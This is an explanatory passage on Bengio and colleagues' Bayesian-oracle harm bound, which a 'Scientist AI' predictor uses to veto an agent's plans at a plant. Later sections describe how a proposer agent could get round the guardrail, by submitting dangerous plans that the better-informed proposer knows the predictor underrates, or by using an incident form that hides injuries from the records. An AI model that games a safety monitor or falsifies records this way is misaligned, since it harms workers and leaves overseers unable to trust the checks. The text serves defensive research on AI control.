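Even an honest predictor may be unsure which theory of the plant is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and his co-authors work out how cautious it should be. If one of several theories is true but nobody knows which, the highest risk that any of them predicts is a safe upper bound. But no plan would ever be approved if every far-fetched theory counted, so the paper's bound ignores theories that the data have made too implausible.

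Suppose the predictor starts with four equally likely theories of how the line behaves in the cold, and the plant's data then change their weights:

| Theory | Weight after the data | Risk of plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 90% | 0.5% |
| A valve sticks | 8% | 0.8% |
| A seal cracks | 1.5% | 20% |
| A pipe bursts | 0.5% | 30% |

The weighted average is 0.96%, so a predictor that averaged the theories would approve plan B. The harm bound is the highest risk under any theory that is plausible enough to keep. With the theories ranked from most to least plausible, a theory is kept if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. With $\alpha$ at 1%, the seal theory needs a weight of 0.995% and stays, while the burst pipe theory needs 1% and drops out. The bound is then 20%, and plan B fails. With $\alpha$ at 2%, the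 seal theory also drops out, the bound falls to 0.8%, and plan B passes.

The guarantee holds because data are unlikely to push the true theory's weight far below its starting value. If that weight starts at $P^*$, the probability that it ever falls below $\delta P^*$ is at most $\delta$. Here $P^*$ is 25%, so there is at most a 4% chance that the weight ever falls below 1%. With $\alpha$ just under 1%, the bound is therefore at least as high as the true risk of every plan at every time, with a probability of about 96%. The data don't have to be independent, which suits a plant whose plans keep changing.

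A simpler rule for independent data takes the theory with the largest product of weight and risk, and uses that theory's risk as the bound. In the table, that theory is "nothing goes wrong" ($90\%\times0.5\%$ is more than $1.5\%\times20\%$), so plan B would pass with a bound of 0.5%. The rule is guaranteed only once there is enough data, and the proof doesn't show how much is enough.

Both rules require the true theory to be among the predictor's theories. A predictor that can express its theories in ordinary language may well include one about seals, which is an advantage over a checking model written by hand. But the longer the list of theories, the smaller $\alpha$ must be to give the same guarantee. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.005%, so the bound has to account for some very implausible theories.

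Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a game with 1,024 possible theories. An agent chose among ten slot machines for up to 25 turns, and a machine exploded if it paid out too much. With $\alpha$ near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With $\alpha$ near one, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as simple averaging. With a large $\alpha$, the bound also usually underestimated the risk of actions that were 50% likely to cause an explosion. Overall it still overestimated risk fairly often, but mainly for less dangerous actions, where caution was least useful.

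The bound has an attractive answer to tampering with records. Suppose one theory predicts injuries and another predicts *recorded* injuries. While the records are accurate, both fit the data equally well, so their relative probabilities don't change, and a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both. If a plan includes an incident form that would hide injuries, the first theory still predicts them, and the bound uses its higher figure. But the bound has to prevent the first use of such a form, because once the form is in use, the theory about records fits the data better and the true theory may no longer be kept.

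### When the proposer still knows more

A confident answer from Scientist AI reflects only the evidence it has. If its data justify a 0.8% risk for plan B, "the risk is below 1%" is an honest and correct answer given those data. Plan B then passes, even if the proposer has read last week's maintenance logs, which Scientist AI lacks, and puts the risk at 20%.

Perfect calibration doesn't prevent this. Suppose the predictor assigns a 0.8% risk to each of 1,000 plans. A bad seal gives 40 of them a 20% risk, and the other 960 are harmless. The predictor is right on average, but a proposer that can tell which 40 have the bad seal, and finds that they produce the most, will submit one of them.

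Bengio recognises that agents might exploit weaknesses in the predictor. He said people would have to design the agents to prevent this and that he had plans for it, but he didn't describe those plans. The managers could give the predictor everything the proposer has read, including the latest logs, and at least as much computation. This would narrow the gap in knowledge, though the proposer may still find a pattern that the predictor misses.

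They could also tell the predictor who chose the plan. If the proposer is ten times as likely to submit any given one of the 40 dangerous plans as any given one of the others, a submitted plan has a 29% chance of being dangerous. The predictor should then raise its estimate from 0.8% to 5.9% and block the plan. But it would also block the harmless plans from that group, and the factor of ten is a guess about what the proposer knows.
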